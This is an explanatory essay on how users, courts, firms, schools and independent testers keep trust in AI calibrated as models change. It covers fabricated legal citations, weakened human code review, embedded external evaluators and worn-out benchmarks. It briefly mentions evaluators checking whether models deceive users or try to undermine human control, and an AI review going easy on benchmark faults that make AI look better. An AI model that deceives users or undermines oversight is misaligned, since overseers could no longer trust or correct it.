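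A rule about an AI's weakness saves effort because people can check only where the AI makes mistakes, but a new release can change where those mistakes occur, as it did for the doctor in Bansal and colleagues' example. An office that checks only the dates in AI answers may then miss more errors than before, even if the AI makes fewer. If the rule took five months to become a habit, it may have been out of date before everyone followed it.

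A procedural rule avoids this problem but may eventually cost more than it saves. If a check always finds the error, it is worth doing when:

error rate × cost of a missed error > cost of a check

If checking a citation takes five minutes and repairing the damage from a false one takes five hours, checking saves time as long as more than about 1.7% of citations are false. At an error rate of 10%, 100 checks take 500 minutes and save 3,000 minutes of repairs. At 1%, they save only 300. If the damage would take 50 hours to repair, checking saves time until the error rate falls below about 0.17%. As error rates fall, an office should therefore keep a rule to check much longer for drug doses than for holiday plans.

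People may stop checking citations too early or too late. At an error rate of 1%, someone checks about 100 citations for each false one she finds. This feels equally pointless whether a mistake would waste five hours or fifty, so she may stop too early where mistakes are serious. Elsewhere, an office may keep checking long after it stops being worthwhile, because nobody wants to be the first to skip a check and let a mistake through.

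Full checking also produces evidence about the AI's reliability, which the office loses if it stops checking. Instead of stopping, it could check 50 citations after each release and return to checking all of them if it finds two or more false ones. If the release had raised the error rate from 1% to 5%, this rule would restore full checking about 72% of the time. If the rate had stayed at 1%, the rule would restore it unnecessarily about 9% of the time. The rule doesn't rely on the AI having a particular weakness, and checking the sample takes little more than four hours per release. But companies don't announce every change, so the office would also have to check samples at regular intervals.

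## What lawyers, programmers and teachers have learned so far

People more easily keep up a rule to check AI's work when they see what happens if they skip it. A programmer often finds out within minutes. A lawyer may wait months until a judge or an opponent looks up a false citation, and a teacher may never know which parts of an essay a chatbot wrote. All three occupations got ChatGPT in late 2022. They differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of fast feedback, but comparing them does show how rules about AI have held up in practice.

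### The rule lawyers already had

US court rules already made lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file, so they didn't need a new norm for AI. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers gave a federal court in New York a brief that cited seven cases ChatGPT had invented. One of the invented decisions named a real judge on its panel. The court imposed a $5,000 penalty after finding that the lawyers had consciously avoided the truth and then misled the court.

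The story spread widely, and the programmer Simon Willison expected it to "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. Two years later, he called that assumption naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025).

In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association (ABA) told lawyers to understand the risks of generative AI and verify what it produces. Judges have issued more than 100 orders about AI use, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), some banning AI-written filings and others requiring lawyers to disclose them. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring everyone who files a document to certify that a human had checked any AI-written text. It dropped the idea because existing rules already required accuracy, as its chief judge explains in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026).

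None of this stopped the cases. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025), 486 that October (Cronkite News, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026).

### Has the norm failed?

The count alone can't answer this, because it depends on several things besides how often people check:

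recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with a false citation × share of those filed unchecked × share of those that a court notices and the database records

The number of AI-assisted filings has almost certainly grown. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) covers about 2.8 million US federal civil cases. People without a lawyer brought 11.3% of cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.9% afterwards, reaching 22.3% in the last quarter studied, in 2025. Cohen-Sasson also examined complaints that people had written without a court form in two large categories of case. After allowing for false positives, about 13.9% of those filed since ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI drafting. The study can't prove that AI caused the rise in filings, but the rise sped up over time, as it would if a new tool were spreading.

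Recording has improved too. Charlotin started the database only in April 2025 and finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. In October 2026 the legal software company Vaquill (2026) counted the US entries that involved lawyers and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 so far. Part of the jump between 2024 and 2025 probably happened because Charlotin had begun looking for cases. However, he said in July 2025 that new cases were appearing every day, so better searching can't explain the whole rise.

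The count began to fall during 2026. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. The last figure exaggerates the drop, because older decisions are still being added to the database. The database grew by 150 cases between Vaquill's count and Robert's article, and at most 117 of those date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 were earlier decisions. The 19% fall from the first quarter to the third is better evidence of a decline, although the third-quarter figure may still rise.

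Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the fall. If he is right, the fall is weak evidence of whether lawyers have learned to check citations. When chatbots invent fewer citations, fewer false ones can reach the courts even if just as many lawyers skip the check.

### A moving error rate

The share of false citations has fallen overall, but not steadily. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight successive versions of ChatGPT's free default model by having each draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts. The study checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases and counted a citation as false if the case didn't exist or had a different name. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false, compared with 1.23% from the best version of GPT-4o, released in mid-2024. The share then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released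 in late 2025.

Suppose a lawyer learned in 2024 that her chatbot invented about one citation in 81. If errors occur independently, a brief with ten citations had about a 12% chance of containing an invented one, compared with about 49% with GPT-5.1. Newer models also put more citations into each document and cite less famous cases, which take longer to check. She could reasonably have relaxed her checking in 2024, but keeping that habit would have been dangerous a year later.

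The test covers models only up to GPT-5.1, and OpenAI has released many since. Later models may invent far fewer cases, which would have to be true for Charlotin's explanation to hold. The test also counted only the most obvious errors, and courts increasingly see subtler ones. Elrod notes in *Fletcher* that the problem is now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters in a public tracker in October 2026 involved a real authority cited for something it doesn't support.

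Demir's own experiment shows how such errors can arise. Six language models had to choose which of several rulings a court had cited, and in 1,670 questions the correct ruling was not among the options. The models could answer "none of these", but they picked a wrong ruling 38% to 86% of the time, depending on the model. Most of the models were small and cheap, so the best systems may do better. A lawyer who has learned to confirm that a case exists will still miss this kind of error unless she also reads the case.

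Automatic checkers don't yet replace reading the text. The best system tested by Liu and colleagues, which used GPT-5 with search tools, found 84% of the errors planted in legal texts, but its combined accuracy score implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms.

### How rare are these cases?

*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), by the software company Clio, counts about 955 documented cases of AI hallucinations among roughly 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. This rate probably understates the problem, because most of the 40 million cases likely involved no AI and many needed no legal research. A useful rate would divide the number of filings with false citations by the number written with AI, but nobody has counted either.

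Cohen-Sasson's figures allow a rough guess at the second number. People without lawyers brought about 6,400 federal civil cases a quarter after ChatGPT's release. If AI drafted 13.9% of those complaints, it drafted about 890 a quarter, roughly as many as the US entries for self-represented people that Vaquill found in the whole database. The true number may be quite different, because the percentage comes from free-form complaints in two categories, and the database also covers state courts and other kinds of document. Even so, most AI-drafted filings evidently never lead to a recorded case, either because their citations are sound or because nobody notices the faulty ones.

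### Lawyers and people without one

The number of US cases more than quadrupled in a year, but the split between lawyers and people representing themselves hardly changed. Cronkite News reported 324 cases, of which 189 (58%) involved people representing themselves and 128 (40%) involved lawyers. A year later, Vaquill counted 1,492 US entries, with 885 (59%) for people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involving lawyers.

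Lawyers' share of the cases stayed the same, which suggests that the warnings may have had little effect. Lawyers had ethics opinions, training and colleagues' public humiliation to learn from, while most people who represent themselves had none of these, so lawyers' share should have shrunk if the warnings had worked. The warnings could still have worked if lawyers took up AI faster than everyone else, or if courts began to check lawyers' briefs more closely, but there is no count of AI use that could test this.

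People without lawyers have little chance to learn from experience. Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI drafting were more likely than others to come from first-time filers. Someone who sues only once has no later case in which to apply the lesson. The complaints with signs of AI drafting also contained more citations, yet courts dismissed 61% of them, compared with 54% of the rest. Liu and colleagues add that self-represented people usually lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases.

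Judges seem to take this into account. New York's state judges haven't imposed large fines on non-lawyers over false AI material, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). Lawyers face a much wider range of penalties. In Vaquill's count of US cases involving lawyers, the median sum is $3,000, but one case cost more than $110,000. In June 2026 another federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months.

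Even a lawyer who is caught learns slowly. In *Fletcher*, about three months after the lawyer filed her brief, the court asked her to explain 21 false quotations and statements in it. Elrod accepts that she hadn't known of the errors until then. The court imposed a $2,500 penalty two months later, after several newer models had come out. It wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been candid, so lawyers learned from the case to admit errors as well as to check for them.

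### Programming: more code, less human review

Programmers get much faster feedback, and the best evidence of what they have done with it comes from one company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told them to double their output with AI within a year. The measure of output was the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to the shared code that colleagues can review before accepting.

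The firm roughly reached the target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and the share written with AI rose from almost none to about 90%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that humans approved without comment stayed at about half.

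The firm produced about 3.1 times as many pull requests as before. People reviewed more than twice as many, but the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

The timing suggests that programmers came to rely more on AI because of their workload, though the steady share of reversals could also mean they had learned how far to rely on its code. AI reviews overtook human ones within months of the order to double output, before the steepest rise in AI-written code, which followed Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The number of reviewers had grown only by half, so each had about twice as much to read. They may have approved more changes without comment because they had no time to review them more closely. The study didn't measure what they believed about the AI.

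The share of reversals is also a limited measure of quality, because it captures only problems that somebody noticed and fixed by undoing the change. As He and colleagues point out, it misses outages, hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain, and many new changes can dilute the share. The average developer's reversals rose by about 40%, although total output rose faster. The study therefore makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but it can't rule out slower damage.

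The firm was keen on AI and paid for unlimited use of it, so its habits may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations working on AI and found a more uneven change. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI got a human review throughout the period. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for most of the gap. Among "fleet operators", the contributors who automated most heavily, the human review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

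Fast feedback may encourage reviewers to approve code changes without reading them, because they rarely see anything go wrong when tests catch most visible faults.

### Schools: rules with other purposes

New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks and devices in January 2023, about five weeks after its launch. Officials cited harm to students' learning and doubts about the accuracy and safety of its answers. The city lifted the ban in May. Its schools chancellor, David Banks, argued that the ban had overlooked how AI could help students and teachers, and that students would need to understand AI in their working lives. His argument didn't depend on ChatGPT's answers having become more accurate.

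Several British universities treated the use of chatbots in assignments as misconduct in early 2023. But that July, the Russell Group of 24 research universities published principles that committed its members to teaching students and staff to use AI well.

Schools ended their bans quickly but were slow to replace them with clear rules. In 2025 surveys by the American research organisation RAND, fewer than half of school principals said their school or district had any policy or guidance on AI, and only about a third of teachers reported a policy on AI and academic honesty. The surveys are better evidence of how many schools had rules than of what those rules allowed. In schools without a policy, each teacher presumably decided alone, so a student could face several different rules in one day.

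Accuracy could settle the rules on AI for lawyers, but not for students. A chatbot that wrote flawless legal briefs would benefit clients and courts, but a student who hands in a chatbot's flawless essay still hasn't practised writing one, and her teacher is less likely to notice. Better models may therefore be a reason for stricter school rules. Teachers had a similar objection to Wikipedia.

A teacher who suspects AI use can easily accuse an honest student. OpenAI released a tool for detecting AI-written text in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because it wasn't accurate enough. In the company's own tests, the tool had wrongly labelled 9% of human-written texts as probably written by AI. At that rate, a teacher who checked 30 honest essays could expect it to wrongly flag two or three.

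Some institutions have adopted rules that depend less on what AI can do. In 2025 the University of Sydney began separating supervised assessments, in which teachers can exclude AI, from open ones, in which students may use it. This arrangement still works when a new model comes out, because teachers no longer have to guess who wrote what. But supervision takes staff time, and it suits a two-hour exam better than a dissertation.

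### Three speeds of learning

| | Law | Programming | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| When an error comes to light | Often months later, if someone looks up the source | Within minutes if a test fails, but perhaps years later for a security hole | Often never |
| Who bears the cost | Clients, opponents and courts, and the filer if caught | Colleagues and customers | The student who learns less or faces a false accusation |
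| What happened to the rules | The duty to check predates AI, but people were still breaking it after three years | Human review weakened in under a year at one firm | Bans ended within months, and many schools still had no policy in 2025 |

Quick feedback was associated with quick adoption, but not with a stable rule for using AI. Within a year, programmers had changed their working habits by loosening the check that could have caught hidden, slow-to-appear faults. Lawyers kept their rule, but thousands of filings broke it.

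In each occupation, a person who skips a check can leave much of the burden to someone else. Liu and colleagues point out that when a lawyer doesn't look up her citations, her opponent, the judge and the court's clerks have to do it. A reviewer who approves code without reading it may have changed teams by the time it fails. Penalties shift some of the burden back. In late 2025, Oregon's Court of Appeals began fining lawyers for each error, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026). These fines give lawyers a reason to check even if they have never seen their own chatbot make a mistake.

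### Rules written for earlier models

In classrooms, advice that relied on a weakness in AI became outdated. In early 2023, teachers often heard that they could defeat ChatGPT by setting questions about recent events, because its training data included little from after 2021. That stopped working once chatbots could search the web.

Orders that ban AI-written court filings date from a time when lawyers had to open a separate chatbot to use AI. Generative AI is now part of ordinary legal research products. The lawyer in *Fletcher* named two of these products among her sources, though she had not mentioned AI in her first explanation to the court. Where a ban remains in force, a lawyer could break it during what she thinks is a normal search. If a firm bans only ChatGPT, its lawyers can still use other tools that invent material. Demir cites a test in which research tools sold to lawyers, some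 advertised as free of hallucinations, gave false information on 17% to 33% of queries.

The ABA's 2024 opinion has aged better because it requires verification without naming a particular model or fault. But the amount of checking it requires depends on the tool and the task. To decide how much to check, a lawyer has to know how reliable her tool is now, and her experience with last year's model may mislead her.

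## Published tests as a substitute for personal experience

That lawyer could learn from a published test how reliable the new version of her tool is before she uses it. Nature's comparison of Wikipedia and Britannica was an early example of one measurement informing far more people than could have made it themselves. If testers measured every release quickly and users believed the results, people could adjust their trust without months of experience with each model.

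### What one test can replace

A user who checks ten answers can't tell whether an update has cut a chatbot's errors from one in ten to one in fifteen. A tester who puts 2,000 questions to each version would detect the improvement about 97% of the time. If marking an answer takes ten minutes, marking all 4,000 takes about 670 hours, or a week's work for 17 people. A million users who each checked one answer would spend about 167,000 hours, and hardly any of them would learn anything about the update.

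That test covers only one kind of task. Testing fifty kinds, with 2,000 questions each, would mean marking 100,000 answers for every new version. About 70 people would have to work full time to finish the marking before the next version arrived six weeks later. A large AI company could afford this, but a small independent tester would have to cover fewer tasks or use software to mark the answers.

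A result helps users only after four steps, each of which can be fast or slow.

| Step | When it goes fast | When it goes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Test the system | Finished before launch | Four months |
| Publish the result | On launch day | Two or three months later |
| Reach users | Within days, if the news covers it | More than a year, or never |
| Change what they do | At their next decision | Never, if they ignore it |

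METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published its test of Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, the day Anthropic launched the model. Reviews of a company's own documents have taken longer. On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed a report from August. An earlier METR (2026) review of a February report came out on 8 May. Companies release models so quickly that a review can appear after a newer model has replaced the one it describes.

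People can also keep citing old results for too long, as they did with the EBU's 45% figure. Someone who hears such a figure without its date may form an outdated belief about a model they have just started using.

### Finnveden's truthfulness reports

In his essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden proposes that independent evaluators publish reports on how truthful AI systems are. The reports would cover:

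- the share of a system's statements that the evaluators consider clearly true, debatable or clearly false
- the results of AI lie-detection tests, which look for signs that the system is being dishonest
- how far the system contradicts itself in different contexts or with different audiences
- whether it becomes more evasive, changes its tone or uses different sources when a question touches on something it might mislead people about, such as politics or its developer's business
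- whether people get better or worse at answering questions about a topic after talking to the system about related topics

The share of a system's statements that are true is the measure closest to what an ordinary user needs, but someone has to judge every statement. Contradictions are easier to find, because a tester doesn't need to know the correct answers. Suppose a tester asks a set of yes-or-no questions twice, in different words, and the system contradicts itself on 6% of them. One answer in each contradictory pair must be wrong, so at least 3% of all its answers are wrong. A tester could calculate this minimum on launch day, though a system that made the same mistakes every time would pass the test.

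Experiments on what people learn from a system take longer, but they can reveal when a system misleads people without stating anything false. For example, every sentence in a description of a drug may be accurate, but if the description leaves out the drug's main risk, readers will do worse on questions about who should avoid it.

Most people can't check a published test report any more than they can check the AI. In *Project ideas*, Finnveden writes that people without the technical knowledge or the time have to rely on track records, or on endorsements from people and institutions they trust. This may work well when models change often, because an evaluator can keep the same methods through a dozen releases. People could learn how far to trust the evaluator, as they did with Wikipedia, and rely on it to keep up with the models. But a reputation can take a long time to build, so Finnveden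 thinks it could be important to start such institutions right away.

### Google DeepMind's requirements

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research, sets out what AI systems should have to demonstrate as sources of knowledge. It starts from the fact that nobody can master every subject, so everyone depends on what others tell them. People trust human experts for their honesty as well as their competence, and institutions such as peer review help keep those experts reliable. The researchers call for something comparable for AI.

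The paper proposes that AI systems meet agreed thresholds of competence in each field before they are widely used. Experts would supervise the tests, including some designed to make the system fail. A fixed set of questions isn't enough for a system that keeps searching for new information, because some of its information will go out of date. If it finds that there is a new pope, for example, it should also update related facts, such as the Catholic Church's views on certain issues.

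Marchal and colleagues also ask for falsifiability, meaning that other people can show a claim to be wrong. They accept that developers can't remove every failure, so they want a system to be able to give the evidence for its conclusion, the weight it gave to conflicting sources and the conditions under which the conclusion would no longer hold. Current models can't do this dependably, because the reasoning they display may be a plausible justification for an answer they would have given anyway. Finally, the paper asks for what it calls epistemic virtue, meaning that the system should avoid false statements, state the limits of its knowledge and revise its claims when the evidence changes.

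The paper also proposes public rules. Before a system works on its own in fields such as medicine and law, people outside the AI companies would help decide how much error is unacceptable. Public logs would record significant updates, and there would be a process for retracting outputs that proved false. Independent tests and clear labels would help people choose between systems.

A pass mark would be easier for users to apply than an error rate. "Approved for questions about drug doses" is easy to remember, and it stays useful through many releases if every new version has to pass again. People could use the logs to see when their experience of a system might be out of date. However, the paper argues for these measures without testing whether they change what users do. It also acknowledges that detailed explanations can backfire, because people may ignore them or trust a system more just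 for giving them.

### What testers publish now

Developers publish a system card for most major models, a long document that reports tests of what the model can do and what harm it might cause. Some cards include error rates on factual questions, but developers often advertise a comparison instead. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 made 33% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.2, which would be true if the error rate had fallen from 15% to 10% or from 3% to 2%. A user needs to know the actual rate to decide whether to check an answer.

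Independent websites run many models through the same tests and rank them. The rankings help people choose a system, but even the top-ranked one may be too unreliable for a particular job. A version label lets a user match a test result to the model she is using, but only if the developer changes the label whenever it changes the model. OpenAI changed GPT-4o without changing its label. A user can learn from release notes that a system has changed, but they rarely give an error rate for her kind of task.

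In late 2026, some outside evaluators gained much closer access to AI companies. Until recently, they often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic can't publish all its safety evidence, because some is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Instead, it lets evaluators examine the evidence and report their conclusions.

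EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require the team to redact certain sensitive findings. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR disclosed which important evidence it couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are but can't check the conclusions for themselves.

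OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control. At its recent pace, OpenAI will launch about three new models in that time. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

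OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes it but agrees that it falls short of the promise. He also quotes OpenAI's explanation that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

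Ordinary users won't learn from any of this work how often ChatGPT gets a date or a dose wrong. They need results for the finished product, while OpenAI's assessors will focus at first on models during training and internal use. Still, the assessors are looking for failures that users could hardly discover alone. If an assistant with access to people's email deceived one user in a million, almost nobody would learn this from experience.

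Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Repeatable tests are especially useful for tracking reliability, because testers can show that a new version is better only if they measured the old one the same way.

### Tests that wear out

Testers can't reuse the same questions forever. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real projects. It became a standard measure of progress, but in February 2026 OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the test. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, so that material must have been in its training data.

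Engineers also reviewed 138 problems that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct programs for not using a function name that the problem didn't mention.

That makes about 82 faulty problems out of 500. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning contained details of a later version of the software. Those 31 problems were worth 6.2 percentage points, about the same as the six-point rise in the best score over six months. Nobody could tell from the scores alone how much of the recent progress came from better programming and how much from memory.

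OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By September 2026 it had withdrawn that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some of the faults understate a model's ability and others overstate it. If the estimate is right, the broken tasks passed by a model scoring 80.3% must make up at least a tenth of the whole test.

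Tests should stay useful for longer if their questions are kept secret. OpenAI now wants experts to write tasks privately and trained reviewers to grade the answers, though it admits that this takes a lot of resources. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) suggests changing the methods periodically so that developers can't tune their models to one measure. Changing a test makes it harder to compare releases, but testers can reduce this problem by running the old and new tests on the same model before they retire the old one.

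### Scores that answer a different question

Many tests measure capability when users need to know about reliability. METR gave Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tested, but it still occasionally misread subtle instructions. These results don't show how often it gets an ordinary request right.

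Even on a test of ordinary tasks, a system's score depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a system gets 98% of geography questions right and 60% of legal ones. It would score about 94% on a test that was 90% geography and 10% law, but 79% on a test split evenly between the two. Two honest testers could therefore publish scores 15 points apart for the same system.

Few users will look up any score, as Forethought admits about the leaderboards it proposes. These would compare AI systems on qualities such as calibration and resistance to flattery, and Forethought intends them for journalists and other influential people. The leaderboards might also help people who never see them, because developers tend to improve what others measure. But those people wouldn't know that the systems had become more reliable, so they might keep trusting them too little.

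### Labels, confidence displays and warnings

When an AI's test results appear next to its answers, people don't have to look them up. The lie-detection experiment showed that stating an AI's accuracy can make people rely less on a weak AI before they have used it.

But an accuracy label applies to every answer, so it can't show users which answers are wrong. A permanent warning that AI can make mistakes doesn't give an error rate, and it stays the same even if an update doubles the errors.

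Warnings about particular answers can help more. Suppose a chatbot gets ten answers in a hundred wrong and marks 20 as doubtful, including seven of the wrong ones. A user who checks the marked answers catches seven mistakes, while 20 random checks would catch two on average. About 96% of the unmarked answers are right. The simulation by Steyvers and colleagues and Li and Steyvers's game with an overconfident AI provide some experimental support for warnings like these, although the game's players had the advantage of immediate feedback.

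People may also follow a misleading display, as readers did with Kittur and colleagues' manipulated panels about Wikipedia articles. An accuracy label left over from the previous release could also mislead people, so developers should remove it when they change the model. None of these experiments can show whether users would notice a new number on a familiar label.

### When AI checks AI

AI could do much of the checking itself. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that as AI automates more research, anyone willing to spend enough on computing power will be able to quickly build strong tools for working out what is true. Such tools could keep up with new releases more easily than panels of experts. But they add much less evidence if they make the same mistakes as the system they check.

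Suppose two AI systems each get 10% of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong. The table shows what their agreement is worth.

| Share of the first system's mistakes that the second also makes | How often they agree | Errors among the answers they agree on |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent mistakes) | 82% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 90% | 5.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

The more mistakes AI systems share, the more often they agree and the weaker their agreement is as evidence that they are right. Marchal and colleagues warn that systems trained on overlapping data for similar purposes may behave alike. They add that several AI agents could create a false consensus by producing content that seems to come from independent sources. Asking the same model twice, or asking a rival that reads the same mistaken web page, therefore provides little extra evidence.

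A checker is more useful when it has evidence that the first system didn't use, such as a court database, the original document or the result of running a program. It can still be wrong, as when the citation checker in Liu and colleagues' test raised false alarms.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro is a good example of AI adding real evidence. The AI agents could run tests and inspect the code, and five engineers judged each task before they used the AI's analysis. The AI review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249. They disagreed most about tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI review did so in 4.1%. The AI review was therefore most lenient about a fault that makes AI look better than it is. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so neither could find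 faults that the filter had missed.

Comparing two AI systems can also reveal a change when nobody knows the right answers. If the two systems in the example make independent mistakes, they disagree on 18% of questions. If an update then doubles the first system's error rate to 20%, they disagree on 26%. An office could put the same 500 questions to both systems after each update and look for a jump in disagreement. Disagreement also rises when an update corrects mistakes that both systems used to make, so a jump wouldn't prove that the update had made the system worse. To find out which had happened, someone would have to look up the right answers, but only for questions on which the systems had begun to disagree.

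## Whether public trust follows reliability

If people have been learning how reliable AI is, whether from checking its answers, from each other or from published tests, their answers to pollsters should have changed as the systems did. Several organisations have asked similar groups the same question in different years. In the United States, use of AI has risen steeply, while most measures of trust have stayed level or fallen.

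Quinnipiac University (2026) asked adults the most useful question, which was how much of the time they could trust the information AI generates. Other pollsters asked broader questions. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on trust in businesses that use AI. In the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults about the companies that develop and use AI. Angus Reid Forum USA's *Americans Skip the Bot Doc* (2026) describes a market-research study of AI in health care.

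| Pollster | Share of US adults who | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Trust AI's information most or almost all of the time | 22% (April 2025) | 21% (March 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | Have used AI to research a topic | 37% (April 2025) | 51% (March 2026) |
| Gallup | Trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Have a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 8% (August 2024) | 8% (February 2026) |
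| Gottfried and colleagues | Use chatbots | 33% (August 2024) | 49% (February 2026) |
| Angus Reid Forum USA | Trust AI in health care | 52% (2024) | 44% (2026) |

Pew used to ask people whether they had ever used a chatbot, and now asks whether they ever use one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and stopped would say yes to the first question and probably no to the second, so the real growth in use may be larger than 16 points.

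### The same answer a year later

The one-point change in Quinnipiac's figure is too small to mean anything. About half of adults said they could trust AI's information "only some of the time" in both years, and the share who said "hardly ever" rose from 24% to 27%.

Reliability changed unevenly over that year. OpenAI reported that one of its models made a third fewer factual errors than another, but its default model had become worse at legal citations by late 2025. Trust didn't rise, even if the answers people got were better on the whole.

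Survey answers could stay the same even if people judged reliability correctly. If a chatbot improved from 80% right to 90% right, someone who judged it accurately would answer "most of the time" in both years. But about three quarters of adults chose a lower answer each time. When European broadcasters tested chatbots on news in mid-2025, 80% of the answers had no significant accuracy problem, so by that standard most Americans expected too little.

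Their answers can be read more generously. The same test found a significant problem, such as a bad source or missing context, in 45% of answers. People may also think that trusting an answer takes more than its being right. Someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones might reasonably say that she can trust only some of them, however accurate the system is.

People also seem to have judged this question separately from their general feelings about AI, which soured over the same eleven months. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, and the share who expected it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. If trust in the information depended only on these general feelings, it should have fallen too. But better answers may have offset the effect of worsening feelings, and two polls are not enough to tell which explanation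 is right.

### Trust in what?

Gallup's respondents came to trust businesses less while rating AI's abilities more highly. In 2023 and 2026, Gallup asked Americans whether AI does particular tasks better than people, worse, or about as well. The share who answered "worse" fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice, mostly because more people answered "about as well". The share who thought AI was better at helping with homework rose from 26% to 29%, and views on hiring recommendations barely changed.

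These are the best signs in any of the public surveys that trust follows reliability, because they concern specific tasks and moved in the same direction as the technology. But they are small given how much chatbots changed over those three years, and Americans still rated AI below people on every task that Gallup repeated. Whether they were wrong to do so depends partly on which people they had in mind, since a chatbot may give worse medical advice than a specialist but better advice than a relative with no medical training.

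Answers about health care moved the other way in the Angus Reid figures. Trust in AI in health care can involve hospital records and insurance decisions as well as medical advice, so someone may think the advice has improved and still not want AI in the clinic.

Confidence in institutions is even less closely tied to AI's accuracy. Gottfried and colleagues found that between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose by 20 points to 74%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in that period, which explains these changes far better than any AI release does. The polling company Morning Consult tracks trust in dozens of AI brands every month, but it asks whether people trust each brand "to do the right thing", according to *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026).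 A company could halve its model's error rate and still lose trust on this measure because of a lawsuit.

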